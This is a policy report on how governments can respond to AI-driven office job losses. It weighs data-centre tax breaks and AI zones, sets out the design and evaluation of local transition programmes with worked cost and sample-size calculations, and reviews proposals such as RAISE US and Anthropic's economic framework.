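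A state can defend its tax exemption by arguing that data centres would otherwise go to its neighbours. As with the factory that chose Ohio over Indiana, the exemption could decide which state gets a data centre while adding hardly any data centres to the country as a whole, because AI companies need the computing power and will put it somewhere. If every state dropped its exemption, most of the same data centres would still be built and the states would collect the tax, but no state can bring that about alone.

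There is a stronger case that the British zones cause investment, because a grid connection can decide whether a developer builds at all. But they may not cause all the investment that ministers attribute to them. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that ten large data centres in the North East had planning permission six months before the government announced the zone there. It also reports that the zone's headline figure of £20 billion was officials' estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. EuropeanPowell is a critic of the zones and advised on the research behind these findings. Planning permission does not guarantee power, so the zone could still decide whether some of the ten are built.

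Faster grid connections for data centres can also displace other investment. The country loses little when the government takes capacity from speculative projects that were never likely to be built. But if a factory or housing estate was ready to use the capacity reserved for a data centre, the jobs lost may be in another industry. A factory could easily employ more people than the data centre with a smaller power supply. The zones would have to publish which projects lost their place in the queue for anyone to work out how often this happens.

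### Who gains near a data centre

The evidence on residents is thin, but property owners seem to do better than workers. Bahar and Wright found that house prices rose by 2% to 5% after a county's first large data centre opened, while wages stayed the same. Both versions of the shift-share study also report higher house prices, and the revised version reports that public water systems had to draw more water.

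Ministers hope that a data centre will attract other companies. Burnham told Parliament in September 2026 that data centres "can be the magnet that clusters in other investment over time". An earlier note, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (Bahar and Wright, 2026), tested a similar idea using online job adverts. After a hyperscale campus opened, adverts from other data-processing firms within five kilometres nearly tripled, relative to areas 25 to 50 kilometres away. Adverts from software publishers and technology consultants did not increase in this way, probably because these firms prefer to be near skilled workers in established technology cities.

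The tripling is based on only 17 campuses, and the note comes from an earlier stage of the research, so the size of the effect is doubtful. The pattern is still plausible, because data centres attract others that can use the same cables, while software firms can use their computing power from anywhere. Hosting a data centre is therefore unlikely to make a town a centre for AI companies.

Public revenue may be the most reliable benefit. In the United States, a hyperscale campus can be one of a county's largest taxpayers, unless the county has given up the tax to attract it. An English council with 100,000 working-age residents and one completed site would keep £5 million to £10 million a year, or £50 to £100 per working-age resident. That is about what the Local Enterprise Growth Initiative spent per head at its peak, but the revenue would last 25 years, compared with five for the initiative.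 Some of the money would otherwise have gone to central government, so the country gains less than the council does.

Residents have had little say over AI zones and data centres. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) found that ministers had met only two community groups about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026, both after choosing those groups' areas as zones. The government had held no national consultation and had published no national assessment of the zones' environmental and social effects. In October 2026 the government was considering whether to require data centres to invest in the communities around them (Collins, 2026, *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*). Such a rule would recover some of the value that developers and landowners gain from cheap power and faster planning, but developers with other sites to choose from could build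 elsewhere.

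## How to design and test a local AI transition programme

A data centre can raise a county's tax revenue while adding hardly any jobs for its residents. A government that wants to help people who lose office work to AI needs a programme built for that purpose, and evaluations of older zones can guide most of its design. In the table, "well supported" means that several careful studies or randomised trials agree, "suggestive" means that there is one good study or a close analogy, and "untested" means that nobody has compared the choice with an alternative.

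| Design choice | Failure it guards against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose areas by layoffs and payroll records, not AI exposure | Aid to places that are doing well | Suggestive |
| Cover a whole commuting area | Jobs that move a few streets for the subsidy | Well supported that small zones move jobs; suggestive that larger ones move fewer |
| Train people for jobs that local employers are filling | New jobs that go to commuters and newcomers | Well supported for applicants who pass an interview; untested for laid-off office workers |
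| Advise firms on reorganising work | Gains that end with the subsidy | Suggestive |
| Top up the pay of people who take worse-paid jobs | Long spells out of work | Suggestive, with mixed results abroad |
| Replace lost tax revenue for a fixed period | Cuts to schools and services after a large layoff | Untested |
| Choose firms by score and pay them after they hire | Windfalls | Suggestive |
| Recover part of the rise in land values | Landowners who collect the subsidy | Untested |

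### Who qualifies, and over what area

AI exposure has not matched layoffs across the United States so far, and it is a poor guide to how people would cope with losing a job. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, count 37.1 million American workers in highly exposed jobs. About 26.5 million work in jobs where the average worker has a high capacity to find other work, while 6.1 million have little capacity to adapt. A programme that divided its money equally among all these workers would give about 71% to the first group and 16% to the second.

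Records of what has already happened are a better guide. An area could qualify when unemployment claims from one group of occupations rise well above their usual level and employers' payroll records show total employment falling. Using both sources helps because claims data arrive quickly but miss freelancers and graduates who never found a first job, while payroll records reflect slower hiring but usually arrive months later. The Upjohn Institute's *Preparing workers for AI* calls for more timely and detailed government labour statistics, which would help.

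A trigger like this selects places just after a bad year, and some of them would recover without help. Their residents still need support in the meantime, but an evaluator has to compare these places with others that were hit equally hard.

People could qualify if they lived or worked in the area before the government announced the programme and have since lost a job for any reason. Requiring proof that AI caused the job loss would repeat the delays that kept many workers out of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Participants should stay eligible if they move away. Young residents who have spent several months looking for a first job need a separate way to qualify, because they have no layoff to report.

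The area should be one in which most people both live and work, since few firms can move across its boundary without losing staff or customers. A larger area spreads the budget over more jobs. Twenty million dollars is about $6,700 a job in a neighbourhood with 3,000 jobs, but only $333 a job in a commuting area with 60,000. A tax break for every employer in the larger area would be too small to notice, so a wide boundary works only for a programme that pays for selected people and projects. Such a programme can still favour poor neighbourhoods by reserving training places for their residents and paying for their bus fares and childcare.

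### What the money buys

Training has the strongest evidence, because researchers have tested it in trials that assigned places by lottery. But most of the people in those trials had low incomes, and a claims manager who earned $70,000 may gain nothing from a course that leads to a $45,000 job in health care. The cost of training also varies widely. In October 2026 Wisconsin gave 82 employers $6.6 million to train 3,823 workers in advanced manufacturing and AI, according to the Office of Governor Tony Evers' *Gov. Evers, DWD Announce $6.6 Million in New Grants* (2026). That is about $1,700 a person, which buys a short course but is too little to expect gains like those in the trials. Employers might also have paid for some of the training without the grants.

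Business advice can be cheap, and in post-war Italy its effects lasted longer than those of new machines. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, wants states to help small and midsize firms use AI, and also to offer tax incentives for data centres and AI start-ups. The advice would probably help local workers more than the tax incentives, provided it goes mainly to firms with customers outside the area, which are less likely to grow by taking business from other local firms.

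Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who accept a lower-paid job, paid for itself in the American evaluation. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops Claude, recommends it in its June economic policy framework but notes that studies from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The state or national government should pay for such a scheme, because a town can't afford to run one alone and has no reason to when its laid-off workers may find their next job elsewhere.

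Anthropic also suggests tax credits for companies that keep their staff and move them into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. These credits have a windfall problem too, because they can pay for jobs the firm would have kept anyway. Suppose a firm with 100 employees plans to cut 20 of them, and the government offers $5,000 for each person it keeps. If the credit saves all 20 jobs, the government pays $500,000, or $25,000 per job saved. If it saves only five, the government pays for 85 people, and each job saved costs $85,000. Restricting the credit to staff who change roles would reduce the total, but employers could relabel ordinary transfers to qualify. Anthropic warns that such credits can also prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud.

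Short-time compensation is a narrower version that pays workers part of their lost wages when an employer cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some of them. The public therefore pays only for hours that the employer has cut. This suits a temporary fall in demand. If software has permanently taken over the work, short-time compensation mostly postpones the layoff, although a year's delay could be worth paying for if people use it to retrain.

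### How to pay firms

California Competes is the best model for awards to firms, with two changes that would make it easier to evaluate and harder to abuse.

The state should count a firm's net new jobs across the whole commuting area. If an insurer closes an office of 40 people and opens one of 50 across town, it should be paid for ten jobs. Officials should also reject projects that have already started, because a signed lease or an equipment order is good evidence that the firm did not need the money. This rule won't exclude a firm that has decided to go ahead but signed nothing.

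A programme should pay firms after they hire, so that the state never has to recover money from firms that miss their targets, as Texas struggled to do. Small firms may need some of the money earlier. Italy paid a third of its grants near the start, which shows that this is workable, although it exposes the government to more risk. Paying in proportion to results also seems sensible. A firm that promised 50 jobs and created 30 would receive 60% of its award and still have a reason to hire more people. Nobody has compared this approach with California's stricter yearly targets.

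### Sharing the rise in land values

Suppose a new power connection raises the value of a site from $5 million to $15 million. A council could buy the land, or an option to buy it at the old price, before announcing the programme. It could then lease the site and keep the rent. Alternatively, it could make the connection conditional on the owner paying the council half of the increase, which would raise $5 million for housing or training.

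A charge on the increase in a site's land value should have little effect on whether anyone builds there, because the landowner cannot move the land. But a developer with several possible sites can respond to a charge by building elsewhere. *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* (Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally, 2026) argues that developers now have fewer alternatives and regions have more leverage, because developers are competing for very large sites, grid access and permits. A council without spare power or land still has little to bargain with. The paper cites early deals in which data-centre companies also agreed to invest in the region, but these deals have not yet been evaluated.

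Tenants need a separate safeguard. If a programme is likely to attract better-paid newcomers, the money is probably best spent on new homes, which would hold rents down for everyone.

### The same $20 million spent two ways

Suppose an office town has lost 2,000 jobs in insurance, payroll and customer service, leaving 60,000 jobs in its commuting area. The state gives it $20 million. One option is a by-right tax credit, which lets any employer claim $5,000 for each new hire until the money runs out. The other is to spend $12 million on conditional awards to selected firms, $6 million on training and $2 million on running and evaluating the scheme.

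| Input | By-right credit | Awards and training | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per job | $5,000 | $10,000 | Assumed; California's awards averaged about $8,600 per promised job |
| Jobs paid for | 4,000 | 1,200 | Calculated |
| But-for share | 10% | 30% | Credit: measured elsewhere, at the generous end for hiring credits. Awards: assumed |
| Jobs lost at other firms, as a share of jobs caused | 25% | 25% | Assumed |
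| Share of remaining jobs that go to original residents who would otherwise be out of work | 40% | 40% | Assumed |
| Yearly pay in a new job | $40,000 | $40,000 | Assumed |
| Training places | None | 600, at $10,000 each | Assumed |
| Yearly gain per trainee | None | $4,200, which is 12% of $35,000 | The 12% is measured, at the low end of the trials; the pay is assumed |

The chain of deductions from the start of the report then gives:

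credit: (4,000 × 10% − 100) × 40% = 120 resident jobs

awards: (1,200 × 30% − 90) × 40% = 108 resident jobs

The credit costs $167,000 per resident job. The awards and training cost $185,000, so a state that looked only at the cost per job would choose the credit. But that figure loads the whole training budget onto the jobs at subsidised firms and counts nothing for the trainees. Extra earnings are a fairer measure:

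credit: 120 × $40,000 = $4.8 million a year

awards and training: 108 × $40,000 + 492 × $4,200 ≈ $6.4 million a year

The second line excludes 108 of the 600 trainees to avoid double counting, since trainees might fill all the new resident jobs. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | By-right credit | Awards and training |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.8 million | $6.4 million |
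| But-for share of the awards is 10% | $4.8 million | $3.8 million |
| But-for share of the credit is 20% | $9.6 million | $6.4 million |
| Training raises nobody's pay | $4.8 million | $4.3 million |
| Half of the jobs caused are lost elsewhere | $3.2 million | $5.1 million |
| Only 20% of remaining jobs go to the intended residents | $2.4 million | $4.5 million |

The but-for share matters most to the comparison. Displacement and the residents' share change both totals but not which option comes out ahead. The credit would come out ahead if its but-for share were above about 13%, or if the awards' share were below about 18%. The 30% but-for share for the awards is also the least well supported number in the example, because research on California shows that its awards raised employment but doesn't provide a believable but-for share.

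Counting only one year of earnings favours the credit. If all the new jobs last three years and the training gains last nine, as they did at Project QUEST in Texas, the credit adds $14.4 million to residents' earnings and the alternative adds about $31.6 million. Nine years is optimistic because QUEST was one unusually good provider. The trials also don't measure losses to applicants who missed out on a vacancy because a trainee filled it. If those losses cancelled half of the trainees' gains, the alternative's yearly total would fall from $6.4 million to $5.4 million.

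On these numbers, the state would do even better if it also spent the $12 million for firms on training. It could train 1,800 people and raise their combined earnings by $7.6 million a year. But a town that has lost 2,000 office jobs is unlikely to have 1,800 suitable applicants, or enough vacancies for them. Awards to firms are worth including only when jobs are scarcer than trained people.

### What current proposals leave out

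The largest American effort is RAISE US, a non-profit that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched in June 2026. It had more than $735 million in commitments by the end of October (Allen, 2026, *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*) and is aiming for $1 billion. Its first partner states are Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah.

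Much of the RAISE US plan fits the evidence. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) describes training linked to employers' demand, pilots of wage insurance and short-time compensation, and public funding that depends on job outcomes instead of enrolment. RAISE US will judge itself by whether workers find and keep good jobs, but the release gives no method for working out which of them would have found those jobs anyway. Without one, finding that 70% of trainees are in work a year later wouldn't show whether the programme had helped most of them or none.

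The four states are at different stages. Arkansas is building an AI tool that directs students and jobseekers to courses and employers. The Office of Governor Wes Moore's *Governor Moore Announces New Workforce Partnership with RAISE US* lists service-year placements in fields such as health care and education, a competitive fund for new ways to help people change careers, and help for laid-off workers who want to start a business. Connecticut's June announcement, the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Announces Connecticut Partnering in RAISE US Initiative* (2026), named no specific programme, and CT Mirror (2026) reported that RAISE US was still setting up in the state in July. The launch release names no programme for Utah either. Statewide schemes avoid the problem of jobs moving a short distance across a zone boundary, but none of these plans directs help to the towns with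 the most layoffs.

Raimondo told the Associated Press that states can test ideas for Congress to adopt later (Boak (2026), *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, expects real-time data on which strategies work best, according to the National Governors Association's *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership*. Real-time data can show who enrolled and who found a job, but not whether a programme raised earnings three years later. Showing that it raised earnings at all requires a comparison group. Maryland's competitive fund could provide one at low cost, since some applicants won't receive funding.

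RAISE US also takes money from companies that sell AI or plan to cut jobs with it, including Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its research arm, the Policy Lab, accepts no corporate contributions. But member companies help design the pilots, and some pilots would pay employers to retain staff, so the companies have an interest in a favourable result. Publishing the evaluation plan before a pilot starts would protect against bias better than the Policy Lab's ban on corporate contributions.

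Brookings's *How new governors and legislators can ready their states* (November 2026) urges states to build their AI economies on workforce skills, adoption by industry and strong physical infrastructure. These are sensible aims for growth, but a state could achieve all of them while its laid-off office workers stayed out of work. Spending on infrastructure also raises land values, so the state would need a way to share the gains.

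The earlier piece, *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), sorts responses into "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that influence employers' and workers' choices, "buffers" that strengthen the safety net, and "shifts" such as a shorter working week. It notes that AI will affect some regions more than others and that long-term joblessness does more harm when it is concentrated in one community. These categories help a state see what it has overlooked, but they don't show which ideas work. Some ideas also can't work locally. If one town restricted automation, an insurer could move its claims department to the next.

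Anthropic's framework similarly argues that a company that slows down alone loses the market to its rivals. Its proposals depend on the national unemployment rate. At about 5%, it would start wage insurance, training grants and savings accounts that give people a stake in economic growth. At about 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and add targeted help for the worst-hit industries. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the framework would consider new taxes, including levies on AI use, though it does not yet endorse any of them.

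A trigger based on the national unemployment rate would miss layoffs in the office town. Losing 2,000 jobs could raise unemployment there by about three percentage points, but would raise the national rate by only around a thousandth of a point. The framework has no rule for choosing places and no trial design, although Anthropic promises to fund research into whether the policies work. Anthropic has a stake in these policies because its products may cause some of the layoffs and it would pay some of the taxes. It cites evidence against several of its own proposals, which is a reason to take them seriously. It has less reason to favour taxes on AI, and leaves them until last.

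### Building in a test

A government can learn much more from a programme if it decides who will not receive it before spending any money. For training, the simplest method is to interview applicants, enter the suitable ones in a lottery and compare the winners with the losers. With 600 places available either way, the lottery changes which suitable applicants get a place but not how many miss out.

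If a state scores firms' bids for awards and sets a cutoff, evaluators can compare firms on either side of it. California's officials limited the usefulness of this comparison by rejecting most firms that met the cutoff. A state could instead fund the best bids, reject the worst, and draw lots among those in between. Officials would still decide wherever bids differ clearly, and the lottery would replace only decisions that are close to guesses.

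When several towns are due to receive a programme, the state can choose at random which ones start now and which start two years later. The later towns are the comparison group until they start. This design suits training better than hiring credits, because employers in the later towns who know a credit is coming may put off hiring until it arrives. That would make the credit look more effective than it is.

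A single lottery will not reveal displacement, so the state also needs untreated commuting areas at two distances from the programme towns, like the rings that researchers drew around older zones. To find out whether trainees take vacancies from other jobseekers, the state might offer places to 20% of laid-off workers in some towns and 60% in others. If workers without a place do worse in the second group of towns, the trainees' gains come partly from jobs those workers would otherwise have got.

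The test depends on following the right people, so before announcing the programme, the state should list everyone who lives or works in the area and link the list to earnings records for the next ten years. State wage records omit people who take jobs in other states, so a bookkeeper whom the programme helped into a better job across the state line would appear to have no earnings. An agreement to share records with other states or the federal government is worth settling at the outset, when it costs little compared with the training.

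### How many places, people and firms

A test can only find an effect that stands out from the ordinary differences between places. For two groups of equal size, the usual rule of thumb is:

number needed in each group ≈ 16 × (normal spread ÷ effect)²

The spread is the standard deviation of the outcome, and the rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose that employment growth over three years typically varies by two percentage points between similar commuting areas:

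| True effect on local employment | Areas needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 4% | 4 |
| 2% | 16 |
| 1% | 64 |
| 0.5% | 256 |

In the worked example, both options add about 0.5% to the town's employment before accounting for who gets the jobs. Detecting that would take 512 areas, and economists divide the United States into only about 700. Adjusting for each area's earlier growth helps a lot, because halving the spread cuts the number needed to a quarter. Even so, with four programme areas and four comparison areas, an evaluator could expect to detect only an effect of 4% or more, and the rule is too optimistic for groups that small. Adding 40 more comparison areas would lower the threshold only to about 3%. Employment totals in the first four RAISE US states will therefore provide almost no evidence of whether its pilots worked.

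People are much easier to study than places because one town has many people to compare. If applicants' yearly earnings have a standard deviation of $20,000, about 360 lottery winners and 360 losers are enough to detect the $4,200 gain. Winners who never start the course reduce the average gap between the groups. If only 70% start, the gap falls to $2,940 and each group needs about 740 people. The town would have to offer about 860 places to fill 600, which would give it enough winners, but it would also need about 860 more suitable applicants for the losing group.

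Firms fall in between. If 90% of winning projects and 63% of losing ones go ahead, the but-for share is 30%, and about 40 firms in each group would be enough to detect a difference. But the state also needs to know whether the share is 30% or 18%, the level below which the credit is the better choice. Telling those apart would take more than 200 firms in each group. One town has too few suitable projects, so several towns would have to use the same scoring rules and pool their results.

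### When to stop

A programme needs a rule for ending it, written before anyone's job or reputation depends on the programme. For training that costs $10,000 a person, a gain of $2,000 a year would cover the cost in five years. The state could therefore decide to continue only if lottery winners earn at least $2,000 a year more than losers two years after the course ends. With 600 people in each group, a programme with no effect would have about a 4% chance of passing, and one with a true gain of $4,200 a year would have about a 3% chance of failing. Counting from the end of the course, rather than from the lottery, makes the state less likely to end a long course before its gains appear.

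For awards, the state could stop accepting bids if losing projects go ahead at least 82% as often as winning ones, which puts the but-for share (the share of winning projects that needed the award to go ahead) at 18% or less. With 100 firms in each group, this rule would stop a programme whose true share is 30% about 2% of the time. With too few firms for that accuracy, the result would mostly reflect chance, so a fixed end date is safer.

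Local aid should also end when the reason for it ends. Money to replace lost tax revenue could fall in steps as the revenue returns, with a limit of perhaps five years. Support for individuals should continue after the town recovers, because the American factory areas regained their jobs but most of the original workers did not get them.

The rule will be hard to keep, because the firms and colleges that receive the money will argue for one more year. The state can make an extension harder to win by holding back the second half of the budget until an independent evaluator has published the results. It should also write the rule into every award from the start. New York lost in court when it applied new conditions to a tax year that had already ended. A firm that agreed to the test in advance has much less to complain about.
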